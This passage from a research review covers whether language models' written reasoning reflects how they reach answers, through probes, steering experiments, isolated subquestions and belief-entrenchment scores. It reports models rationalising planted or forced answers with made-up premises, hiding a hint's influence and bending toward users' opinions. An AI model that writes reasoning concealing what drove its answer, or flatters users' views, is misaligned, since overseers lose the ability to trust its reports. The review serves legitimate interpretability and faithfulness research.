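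On short biographies, an automatic fact-checker supported 55.9% of the statements in Llama's ordinary replies. The figure rose to 60.8% when the model checked its draft in the same context, and to 63.7% when it answered the checking questions separately. An additional step, in which the model explicitly compared each answer with the draft, raised it to 71.4%. So checking helped even with the draft in view, which would be surprising if everything after an early answer were rationalisation. Isolation made the checks somewhat better, and comparing the answers with the draft helped more than isolation did. (The revised biographies were also shorter, with about 12 facts instead of 17.)

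Hiding the draft seems to matter more than separating the questions. On the lists of people, 29% of the names were correct when the model checked them with the draft in view. Without the draft, 36% were correct when it answered all the checking questions together, and 32% when it answered each one separately. With only 56 lists, the difference between the last two may not mean much.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a way to train a model to check its answers this way. The model learns from examples in which it answers a question, answers a related checking question without relying on its first answer, and then answers the original question again.

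### What isolation costs

In the 2023 study, factored decomposition scored 4.2 points lower than a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had told the model to imagine that someone else would see each subquestion without the original problem, and to avoid phrases like "the teacher" unless it explained who the teacher was. It still sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone. The answering model could reply "Unknown", as it should when asked for the name of an unspecified dog, but the model writing the subquestions sometimes repeated the unanswerable question instead of fixing it. In other cases, the answers supported several options.

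Isolation also removes useful context. For example, the rest of a question can show which of two people with the same name it refers to. In the vampire example, the model that answered the last subquestion might have avoided "a new moon" if it had seen the options.

These drawbacks nearly disappear when each step needs very little information. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks move one at a time between three pegs and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate model call that received only the information needed for that move. Their system completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that had not been trained to reason.

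Isolation made this possible partly because it let them correct errors at every step. The software sampled answers for each move until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the right one wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of an error to about one in a million per move, which gives roughly a one in three chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four votes raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to about 99%. Voting only helps if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. The researchers also divided the puzzle into steps themselves, and ordinary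 questions don't come already divided.

A crowded context can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found this effect when a problem was given alongside a second problem or after a long passage of Shakespeare, compared with the same problem given alone. Systems that carry out long tasks now commonly isolate parts of the work in separate contexts. According to *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Code can delegate work to subagents with their own context windows, partly to keep irrelevant material out of the main conversation.

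### How general the trade-off is

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between faithful reasoning and accuracy. This holds for their ordinary questions, but not for the ones with a planted wrong answer. Based on their averages, factored decomposition would be more accurate than a chain of thought if more than about 35% of prompts contained a wrong suggestion. The threshold would be higher if other prompts contained correct suggestions, which would probably help a chain of thought more. Most systems are unlikely to receive that many wrong suggestions, but one whose users argue for their own views might.

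The trade-off may also depend on the model. The researchers thought that training a model to decompose questions might improve both accuracy and faithfulness. Han and colleagues found that accuracy and faithfulness were almost unrelated across the newer reasoning models they tested, so their results don't suggest that accurate models must be unfaithful. But they compared different models and tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how changing the prompt affects a single model.

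One model and four multiple-choice tests aren't enough to settle this. Two of the tests had only two options, so a planted wrong answer was the only alternative to the right one, which probably distorted its effect. For every method, the researchers also took five samples and kept the one that a separate model, trained on human preferences, scored highest. If that model favoured replies that agreed with the user, it could have made the planted answer more effective wherever that answer was visible. Multiple-choice tests also don't show how the method would perform on open questions, where the right subquestions are often much less clear.

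No one appears to have directly replicated the faithfulness tests on recent models. For accuracy, the closest study is by Madhwal and colleagues, who found that separate prompts usually lowered the strongest models' scores, so the loss of accuracy from isolation has persisted. It is unknown whether isolation still makes the verdict depend more on the written answers. This is harder to test on reasoning models, because they can think at length before answering each subquestion and again before combining the answers.

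## Looking for the answer inside the model before it reasons

When a model answers a subquestion in a separate context, that context can leave out the user's opinion or the model's own draft, but not an answer the model computes as soon as it reads the question. If that answer already determines the verdict, asking for the reasoning first changes the order of the text but not the verdict. Lanham and colleagues looked for this by cutting or altering the reasoning. Other researchers look for the answer in the model's activations before the model has written anything.

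### Probes, AUC and steering

For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave a model 500 yes-or-no questions, saved the numbers from one layer at the last token before the reasoning, and let the model finish. They averaged the lists for the questions it went on to answer yes, did the same for the questions it answered no, and subtracted:

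w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely that question's activations align with *w*. Closer alignment makes a yes more likely.

The usual measure of such predictions is the *AUC*, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer yes gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it will answer no. At 0.5 the probe is no better than a coin toss, and at 1.0 every yes question scores higher than every no question. For example, if two yes questions score 0.3 and 0.1 and two no questions score 0.2 and −0.1, the yes question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

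Even a high AUC doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe has found. *Steering* is a test of cause. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of *w* to its activations,

x′ = x + αw,

and check whether the answer changes. Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so they compare the result with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to *w*.

### Answers that are readable before the first step

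Cox and colleagues tested five small models, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about the order of three things fits the clues. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon.

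| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

On the tasks where reasoning barely helped, a probe could predict the model's final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, even when that answer was wrong. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.67, but the actual probe had an AUC of 0.99.

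The pattern is less consistent for individual models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, but its answers were also the easiest to predict before it reasoned, with an AUC of 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had an AUC of 0.69. It was right only 62% of the time, and its answers may have been hard to predict because they were partly guesses. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

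A high AUC doesn't prove that the reasoning was unnecessary. The AUC for Gemma 2 9B on the sports task was 0.96, but 52% of the model's originally correct answers changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots.

Reasoning models can also lean towards a choice before they reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three.

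The AUC then fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1.0 by the end. The probe's predicted choices before the reasoning and at its end matched more than 80% of the time. This agreement is strong, but the reasoning could still have changed the choice in up to a fifth of cases. The choice is also often easy, since it may only require noticing whether any listed tool fits the request.

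It is harder to predict whether a model will adopt an answer planted in its prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They kept only the responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint, then trained probes to predict, before any reasoning, whether the model would switch to the hinted option. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. The probes may partly have detected how unsure the model was, since an unsure model is presumably more likely to take a hint.

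When a model chooses the hinted option, it may have followed the hint, or it may have preferred that option anyway. A probe applied before the reasoning distinguished these two cases about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

The most effective hint in this study closely resembled the premature verdict that Reynolds and McDonell warned about. The experimenters put "The answer is (A)" into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. In Young's experiments, telling a model that it had chosen an option in an earlier conversation changed fewer answers than any other hint. The two studies used different models and questions, but perhaps a verdict has more influence when it appears as the model's own reply than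 when someone reports it.

### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether their direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the wrong answer. This changed answers more often than steering in random directions did, in every combination of model and task. Random steering also had a considerable effect, because a sufficiently disrupted model starts guessing and is wrong about half the time. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random steering disrupted less.

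The steered models still wrote reasoning, and some of it looked like rationalisation. One model judged a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible after writing that he is a basketball player. In a question about golf, one clue was that Mel finished above Ada. The steered model reversed this and concluded that Ada had come first. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that same statement implausible.

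These are the cleaner examples. The researchers had GPT-5 mini classify the reasoning in a sample of 200 steered responses. It labeled 47 as having a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults. Some of those 108 were gibberish. It labeled the remaining 5 as sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong. When GPT-5 mini classified the same responses again, about one label in five changed.

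Cox and colleagues see the invented premises as a sign that the model could still reason and was working towards a fixed answer, and the conclusions that don't follow as a sign that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. But they steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. Steering the answer directly would explain why some conclusions don't follow from the text, while steering the reasoning would explain the false premises, which would then lead to the wrong answer through ordinary reasoning. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer. The researchers leave open whether it does so by changing a decision the model had already made.

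Esakkiraja and colleagues steered their models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how many times out of 100 the strongest steering changed the model's choice in each case.

| Model | When2Call, away from a tool | When2Call, towards a tool | BFCL, away from a tool | BFCL, towards a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
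| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices at all, so the effect isn't just general disruption.

In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted that the tool was for volume, but reasoned that the user might want the song and that this was the tool it had. It then set the volume to 100. Two other models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had justified the call with made-up facts, default values or user wishes.

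Pushing a model away from a tool more often produced indecision. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one immediately. When steered away from searching, it considered whether it also needed to know the state, wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, and then asked the user for more information.

These models rationalised choices that the experimenters had forced on them, so the results don't show how often they rationalise choices made without interference. In all four of the table's comparisons, steering changed Qwen3-4B's choices more often with reasoning on than with it off. Switching reasoning on should make little difference if it only follows a decision already made. The researchers steered throughout the response, so a long chain of thought gave the steering many more tokens to act on, and it may have worked largely by changing what the model wrote.

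Without any steering, Cox and colleagues' misleading reasoning overturned more than half of each model's correct answers on anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% on social acceptability. On both tasks, the answers could be read almost perfectly from inside the models before the models reasoned, so an answer's readability is a poor guide to how easily misleading reasoning will overturn it.

In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, the early answer was much harder to read on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed the model's answers only slightly more often than random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out most answers in the chain of thought, although their steering method may not suit this model.

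### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on MMLU, where most questions call for recall, and on the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe, they interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

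A probe that used the activations of only one token did little better than chance. The successful probe combined information from all the tokens so far and learned during training which to weight most heavily.

If the reasoning is producing the answer, the probe and the reader of the text should improve together. The researchers therefore measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. So a simple division between easy and hard questions fits DeepSeek-R1 very well but GPT-OSS less well.

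When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start and stayed there. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, it likewise started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%.

On a question about Python code, however, the probe's prediction changed late. It initially predicted option B, with about 90% confidence after the model had discussed each option. At the 38th step, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, whose syntax differs from that of Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Anyone who had stopped the model at 90% confidence would have recorded a wrong answer as its early decision.

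DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout the response, and in 4.5% otherwise. So these steps tend to accompany real uncertainty. But when the researchers checked whether a particular one came within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction, the results varied between models and question sets and depended on the settings they chose. A reader therefore can't assume that a "wait" in the text marks the point where the model's internal answer changed.

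Stopping early tests how much of the reasoning was needed. On MMLU, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's summary gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.) So even on the hard questions, the model wrote much of its text after the probe could already read the answer.

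### A decision, or just the next word?

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) challenges the usual reading of such results. A model that weighs several options has to name them, and just before it writes "B", its activations must contain the information needed to write "B". If "B" turns out to be the final answer, a probe for the final answer can succeed at that point even if the model hasn't decided anything.

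To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the option the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer, both from the same token. The two targets differed at the tokens they chose, which came just before the model named a wrong option, in responses that hadn't yet mentioned the right one but later answered correctly. The questions were artificial puzzles with several candidate answers.

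| Model | Option about to be named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes predicted the next option very well but could hardly predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B's conclusions, their accuracy on the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

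Han and colleagues also checked that their probe could have detected an early answer if one existed. They added a signal for the correct candidate to the activations. Even at a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe can therefore detect that kind of signal, but a model might encode its answer in some other way.

The puzzles take several steps, and Llama 3.1 8B answered them no better than chance without reasoning. The model was therefore unlikely to contain an answer early on, so the result doesn't contradict Boppana and colleagues' findings on recall.

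A more direct comparison used MMLU questions and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe recovered the final answer letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. That difference could easily be chance. By the end of the reasoning, it did so 91.5% of the time.

Han and colleagues don't present this apparent failure to reproduce the early answers as a refutation. Their probe used only the last 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues' probe used all the tokens so far. One of their checks also failed, because the model tended to discuss the options in order, which made the next option partly predictable even from shuffled data. They therefore left the whole experiment out of their main conclusions. The narrower probe may explain the low figure, since Boppana and colleagues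 also tested a model of the same type and size, and they describe only the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version as starting near chance.

Han and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, using a probe that used the whole text so far. On 467 MMLU questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23.0. The final-answer probe was still 40.2 points above baseline before the model mentioned any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.

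So the strongest critique of early decodability also contains some of the better evidence for it. Han and colleagues can't say why the two settings differ, because the model, the questions, the chosen tokens and the probe all changed between them. They tried to test two models the same way on both kinds of question, but the probes for the next option didn't learn properly on the puzzles. They stress that this failure isn't evidence that the information is absent. Their study covers four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, three of them related to Qwen, and the main result comes only from responses that ended correctly.

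Their causal tests were inconclusive. Steering changed none of 400 answers, even when applied right at the answer, where it should have worked, so they drew no conclusion from it. They also replaced the activations just before one option with those from just before another. This changed which option the model named next in 70% of cases, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This exploratory test suggests that, in these puzzles, the option the model is discussing and its final answer are largely separate.

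Confusing the verdict with the next word is mainly a problem for probes applied in the middle of the reasoning. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. took their main readings before the reasoning, when the next word would normally start an explanation, not name an option.

The more general objection, that information readable from the activations need not be a decision, also applies to them, and several results support it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover which option a hint had suggested from the activations at the end of the reasoning, even when the model had rejected that option. In one of their tests on Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of this recovery was 99% at the start of the reasoning, almost down to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. The car wash runs in which Jo's model leaned towards walking but ended up recommending driving are another example.

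*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about arithmetic. Probes could detect information about carried digits from the prompt onwards, but the answer the model gave when asked directly kept changing during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking whether the model currently prefers the decoded answer, whether that preference lasts, and whether changing it changes the outcome.

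### What is settled before the reasoning and what during it

Scalena and colleagues come closest to meeting those conditions, because they interrupted the model after every sentence and had it answer. They studied three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science, and kept only questions that the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning. The answer became stable at a single step that stood out from the others. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to MATH-500 competition problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

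The text before that step affected the answer much more than the text after it. The researchers randomly changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to harder competition problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when the changes came after the turning point, and in 61% when they came before it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers also deleted everything after the turning point when they changed the earlier text, and the model might have used that deleted text to correct the errors. Much of the later text consisted of doubts and rechecks that no longer affected the answer.

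The turning point depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. Depending on the question set, Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues had found that difficulty mattered most, but they included many questions that a model could answer at once, while Scalena and colleagues removed such questions from their sets. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model needs to reason at all, while its training determines how long it continues after finding an answer.

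*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested whether models used their chains of thought only as extra room for hidden computation. The experimenters replaced each chain with one of similar length that the same model had written for a different question. On average, this made the original answer less likely in every model tested. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, although a chain about another question might also have misled the model.

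Models are most likely to have an answer before they reason when a question mainly requires recall or recognition. Such questions include many knowledge questions, for large models, and simple judgements such as spotting an anachronism or seeing that no tool fits a request. The early answer is often more a strong leaning than a decision, since misleading text or a late realisation can still overturn it. Models seem to work out the answers to multi-step deductions, competition mathematics and difficult science questions mostly during the reasoning, and may keep writing long after they have the answer.

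One model can recall the answer to a question that another has to work out. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues used a probe to predict the full DeepSeek-R1's final answer with high accuracy almost from the start of its reasoning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

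## Forecasts and open questions: do beliefs follow the reasoning?

The experiments so far mostly used questions with known answers. Many questions that call for truth-seeking, such as whether a moral view is defensible, have no answer key, and forecasts can't be checked until later. Researchers can still measure how a reasoner's confidence changes, since this requires only its confidence in an answer before and after reasoning.

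### A predictable change of mind

Suppose you think a bill has an 80% chance of passing, and you are about to learn whether the committee chair supports it. You expect support with a probability of 80%, and that would raise your estimate to 90%. Opposition would lower it to 40%. Weighted by how likely each is, the average of these two future beliefs is the belief you hold now:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

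This is the *martingale property*, and it holds for anyone who updates by the rules of probability. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today. With *b₀* for the belief before reasoning and *b₁* for the belief after it,

E[b₁ − b₀ | b₀ = p] = 0 for every p.

A single update can be large, but nobody should be able to predict its direction from the starting belief.

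Now suppose that when the chair opposes the bill, you find excuses and drop only to 70%. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, so anyone who knows you start at 80% can predict a rise of 6 points. If you are just as stubborn about bills you expect to fail, a starting belief of 20% will drop to 14% on average.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this tendency *belief entrenchment*. They measure it by fitting a straight line to the updates on many questions:

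b₁ − b₀ = c + M × b₀ + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. In the example, the update goes from −0.06 at a starting belief of 0.2 to +0.06 at 0.8, so *M* is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2. A rational reasoner scores zero. A negative score means the reasoner tends to retreat from its starting view. Entrenchment is a milder fault than the rationalisation Yudkowsky described, because an entrenched reasoner can still change its mind, though it does so less often than it should.

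### Entrenchment in six models

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved after the models' training data ended. The second was opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. For the third, the model played the area chair of a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews from OpenReview. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves.

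Because models report their own confidence badly, GPT-4o served as a judge and estimated the probability of "yes" for the starting point and for each step. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, who each covered about 20 problems. However, the judge was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score measures how the text would affect a reader's view, which may differ from what the model believed. The judge also read all the steps before rating any of them, so later steps could have influenced its ratings of earlier ones.

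With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 50 points apart are 55 points apart after one step of reasoning, and the gap may grow over several steps. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was significantly less entrenched than the others.

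None of the 18 debate scores for forecasting differed significantly from zero, but on conference papers debate scores averaged 0.14, well above those for step-by-step reasoning.

A positive score can also come from underconfidence in a model's first ratings. Suppose that claims a model first rates at 60% turn out to be true 80% of the time. Good reasoning should then raise those ratings on average, and the model will look entrenched even though its reasoning is sound. This may partly explain the positive scores, because the models' beliefs did tend to move slightly towards the truth.

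Even so, the more entrenched combinations were less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above it. This is a correlation, and whatever makes a model reason badly could cause both the entrenchment and the inaccuracy. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link for conference papers, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions.

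### Telling a model that it may be wrong

The same experiment tested whether asking for a better process reduces entrenchment. A critical-thinking prompt began "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong" and warned the model against reinforcing its existing beliefs. A "prior-conforming" prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at another view. A third condition had no system prompt.

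The overall averages were 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the prior-conforming one, each with a margin of error of 0.014 to 0.018. Averaging the six models' step-by-step scores separately for each kind of question shows more:

| Questions | No system prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
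| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Conference papers | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The critical-thinking prompt made a visible difference only in forecasting, and nearly all of the difference came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Three of the other five models became slightly more entrenched.

In the last cell of the table, a prompt designed to force entrenchment seems to have removed it, because three of the six models had negative scores. One possible reason is that the first rating represented a point before the model had written anything. The judge had no statement to base it on, so the rating may have reflected the judge's own view of the paper instead of the belief the model went on to defend. The published averages hide this anomaly. The average for conference papers, 0.086, matches the individual scores only if the negative ones are counted as positive.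 With the negative signs kept, it would be 0.057.

He and colleagues suggest that training has already given the models most of what a critical-thinking prompt could add. The prompt was also a weak version of what Reynolds and McDonell had in mind, because it asked for an attitude but gave no procedure. The model was also already thinking step by step in all three conditions.

### A user's unexplained opinion

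*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a LessWrong post that came from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety research, describes truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it absorbed in training. For example, a model in 1543, trained mostly on church texts, would be honest in saying that heliocentrism was false, because it would believe that. To seek the truth, it would have to notice that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's announcements.

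The post lists seven ways to fall short of this, including confirmation bias (measured with the Martingale Score), repeating common wisdom, and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. Another is "latent sycophancy", which resembles the effect of planted answers in multiple-choice tests. In the experiment, a user supported the false answer to a two-sided question without giving any reason. The false answer was also the easier one to justify. The model became less accurate, and it was less likely to mention the considerations on the other side, which were harder to think of but made more sense. So the opinion affected what the model looked for as well as its conclusion. (The experimenters didn't look inside the model, so it may have had thoughts that it left out of the text.)

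System prompts made some difference to forecasts. Averaged over eight models, the Brier score ranged from 0.215 with the best prompt to 0.235 with the worst. The models, which differed in size by a factor of about 100, ranged from 0.20 to 0.27, and a human crowd scored 0.15. By the post's estimate, the effect of prompt design was therefore roughly 30% of the effect of scale. That comparison favors prompting, because the gap between the best and worst prompts is a poor measure of how much the best one improves on an ordinary request. A prompt's performance on forecasts also did not correlate with its performance on paper reviews, which is evidence against a single truth-seeking prompt that works everywhere.

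Training the process also had mixed results. The experimenters rewarded a model for mentioning considerations that people had raised, without penalising it for adding others or for reaching a different conclusion. The model became much better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at judging them.

### Forecasting procedures, scored against events

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of process prompts on forecasting questions, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They put 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability. Another 37 prompts each added one idea, many of them from research on human forecasters. The table shows how some of these prompts changed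 the Brier score, which averaged between 0.21 and 0.23 depending on the model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| The historical frequency of similar events, then adjustments | −0.011 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 |
| A list of reasons for and against | −0.009 |
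| Key events, each with a probability, then combined | +0.007 |
| A prior probability, updated after each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Five candidate answers, an evaluation of each, then a choice | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both worsened forecasts by around 15%. A simpler analysis also found significant gains from the first two prompts and from one that asked for a general principle first. But it treated all the forecasts as independent, even though they came from the same 100 questions.

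Asking for Bayesian reasoning did a surprising amount of harm. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying calculation. Forecasts with this prompt were also the most confident, averaging 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control, and the Brier score penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts averaged about 17 points from 50% with both step-by-step reasoning and the five-candidates prompt, and only the five-candidates prompt did harm.

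Of the 37 prompts, the five-candidates prompt is the most similar to "Let's consider each of these answer choices". But a probability has no natural list of options, and a model that picks one of five estimates discards any information in the other four.

A second study combined the more promising ideas, added prompts from other research, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of its 18 prompts significantly improved on the control in the main analysis. Asking for frequencies of past events and step-by-step reasoning had an estimated effect of zero. One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, made forecasts significantly worse (+0.023). It told the model to state its odds near the start, name two or three related events, give new odds assuming each one happened, and then settle on a final figure. This result fits the warning about early verdicts, but the prompt differed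 from the control in too many ways to show that stating odds early caused the harm.

None of these models could look up news, and a procedure for weighing evidence can't do much without evidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports the same problem with newer models. Without internet access, frontier models barely beat a predictor that always gives the outcome's average frequency, and models that did better on reasoning benchmarks didn't make better forecasts.

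Training has done more for forecasting than prompting has. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* cites work in which models trained by reinforcement learning rivalled or surpassed human forecasters. Its own experiments, on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, show that such a model's reasoning can still be an incomplete guide to its forecast. When the experimenters removed an article that had strongly influenced a forecast, the written reasoning failed to reflect the change in 23% of cases. When they instead added fabricated evidence to the prompt, the reasoning failed to reflect its influence in only 2.9% of cases.

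### Passing the test while knowing little

The models that He and colleagues studied reasoned without receiving new information. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they received new data. Each model chose a batch of chemical or biological experiments, saw the results, and chose again. The Martingale Scores were negative throughout, meaning that the models overreacted to the data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. Entrenchment is therefore not a fixed trait of language models, and it may depend on whether a model is reading new results or only its own arguments.

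Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. If a judge happens to rate a belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, and this looks like a retreat. With variance *V* in the true beliefs and *σ²* in the judge's errors, a perfectly rational reasoner has an expected score of

−σ² / (V + σ²),

which is below zero. In their simulation, such a reasoner scored −0.035 before they corrected for the errors and 0.002 afterwards. The bias is almost as large as the average entrenchment in forecasting, 0.037, but in the opposite direction. If the GPT-4o judge's errors were independent from one rating to the next, its models were more entrenched than the published scores suggest.

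A model can get a perfect score of zero for bad reasons. Under internal pre-commitment, the reasoning has no effect on the model's estimates, so there are no updates to predict and the score is zero. A model that raised every estimate by five points would also score zero, because the score uses only the slope of the line. So would a forecaster who knows only that 30% of such events happen and says 30% every time, despite being unable to tell one event from another.

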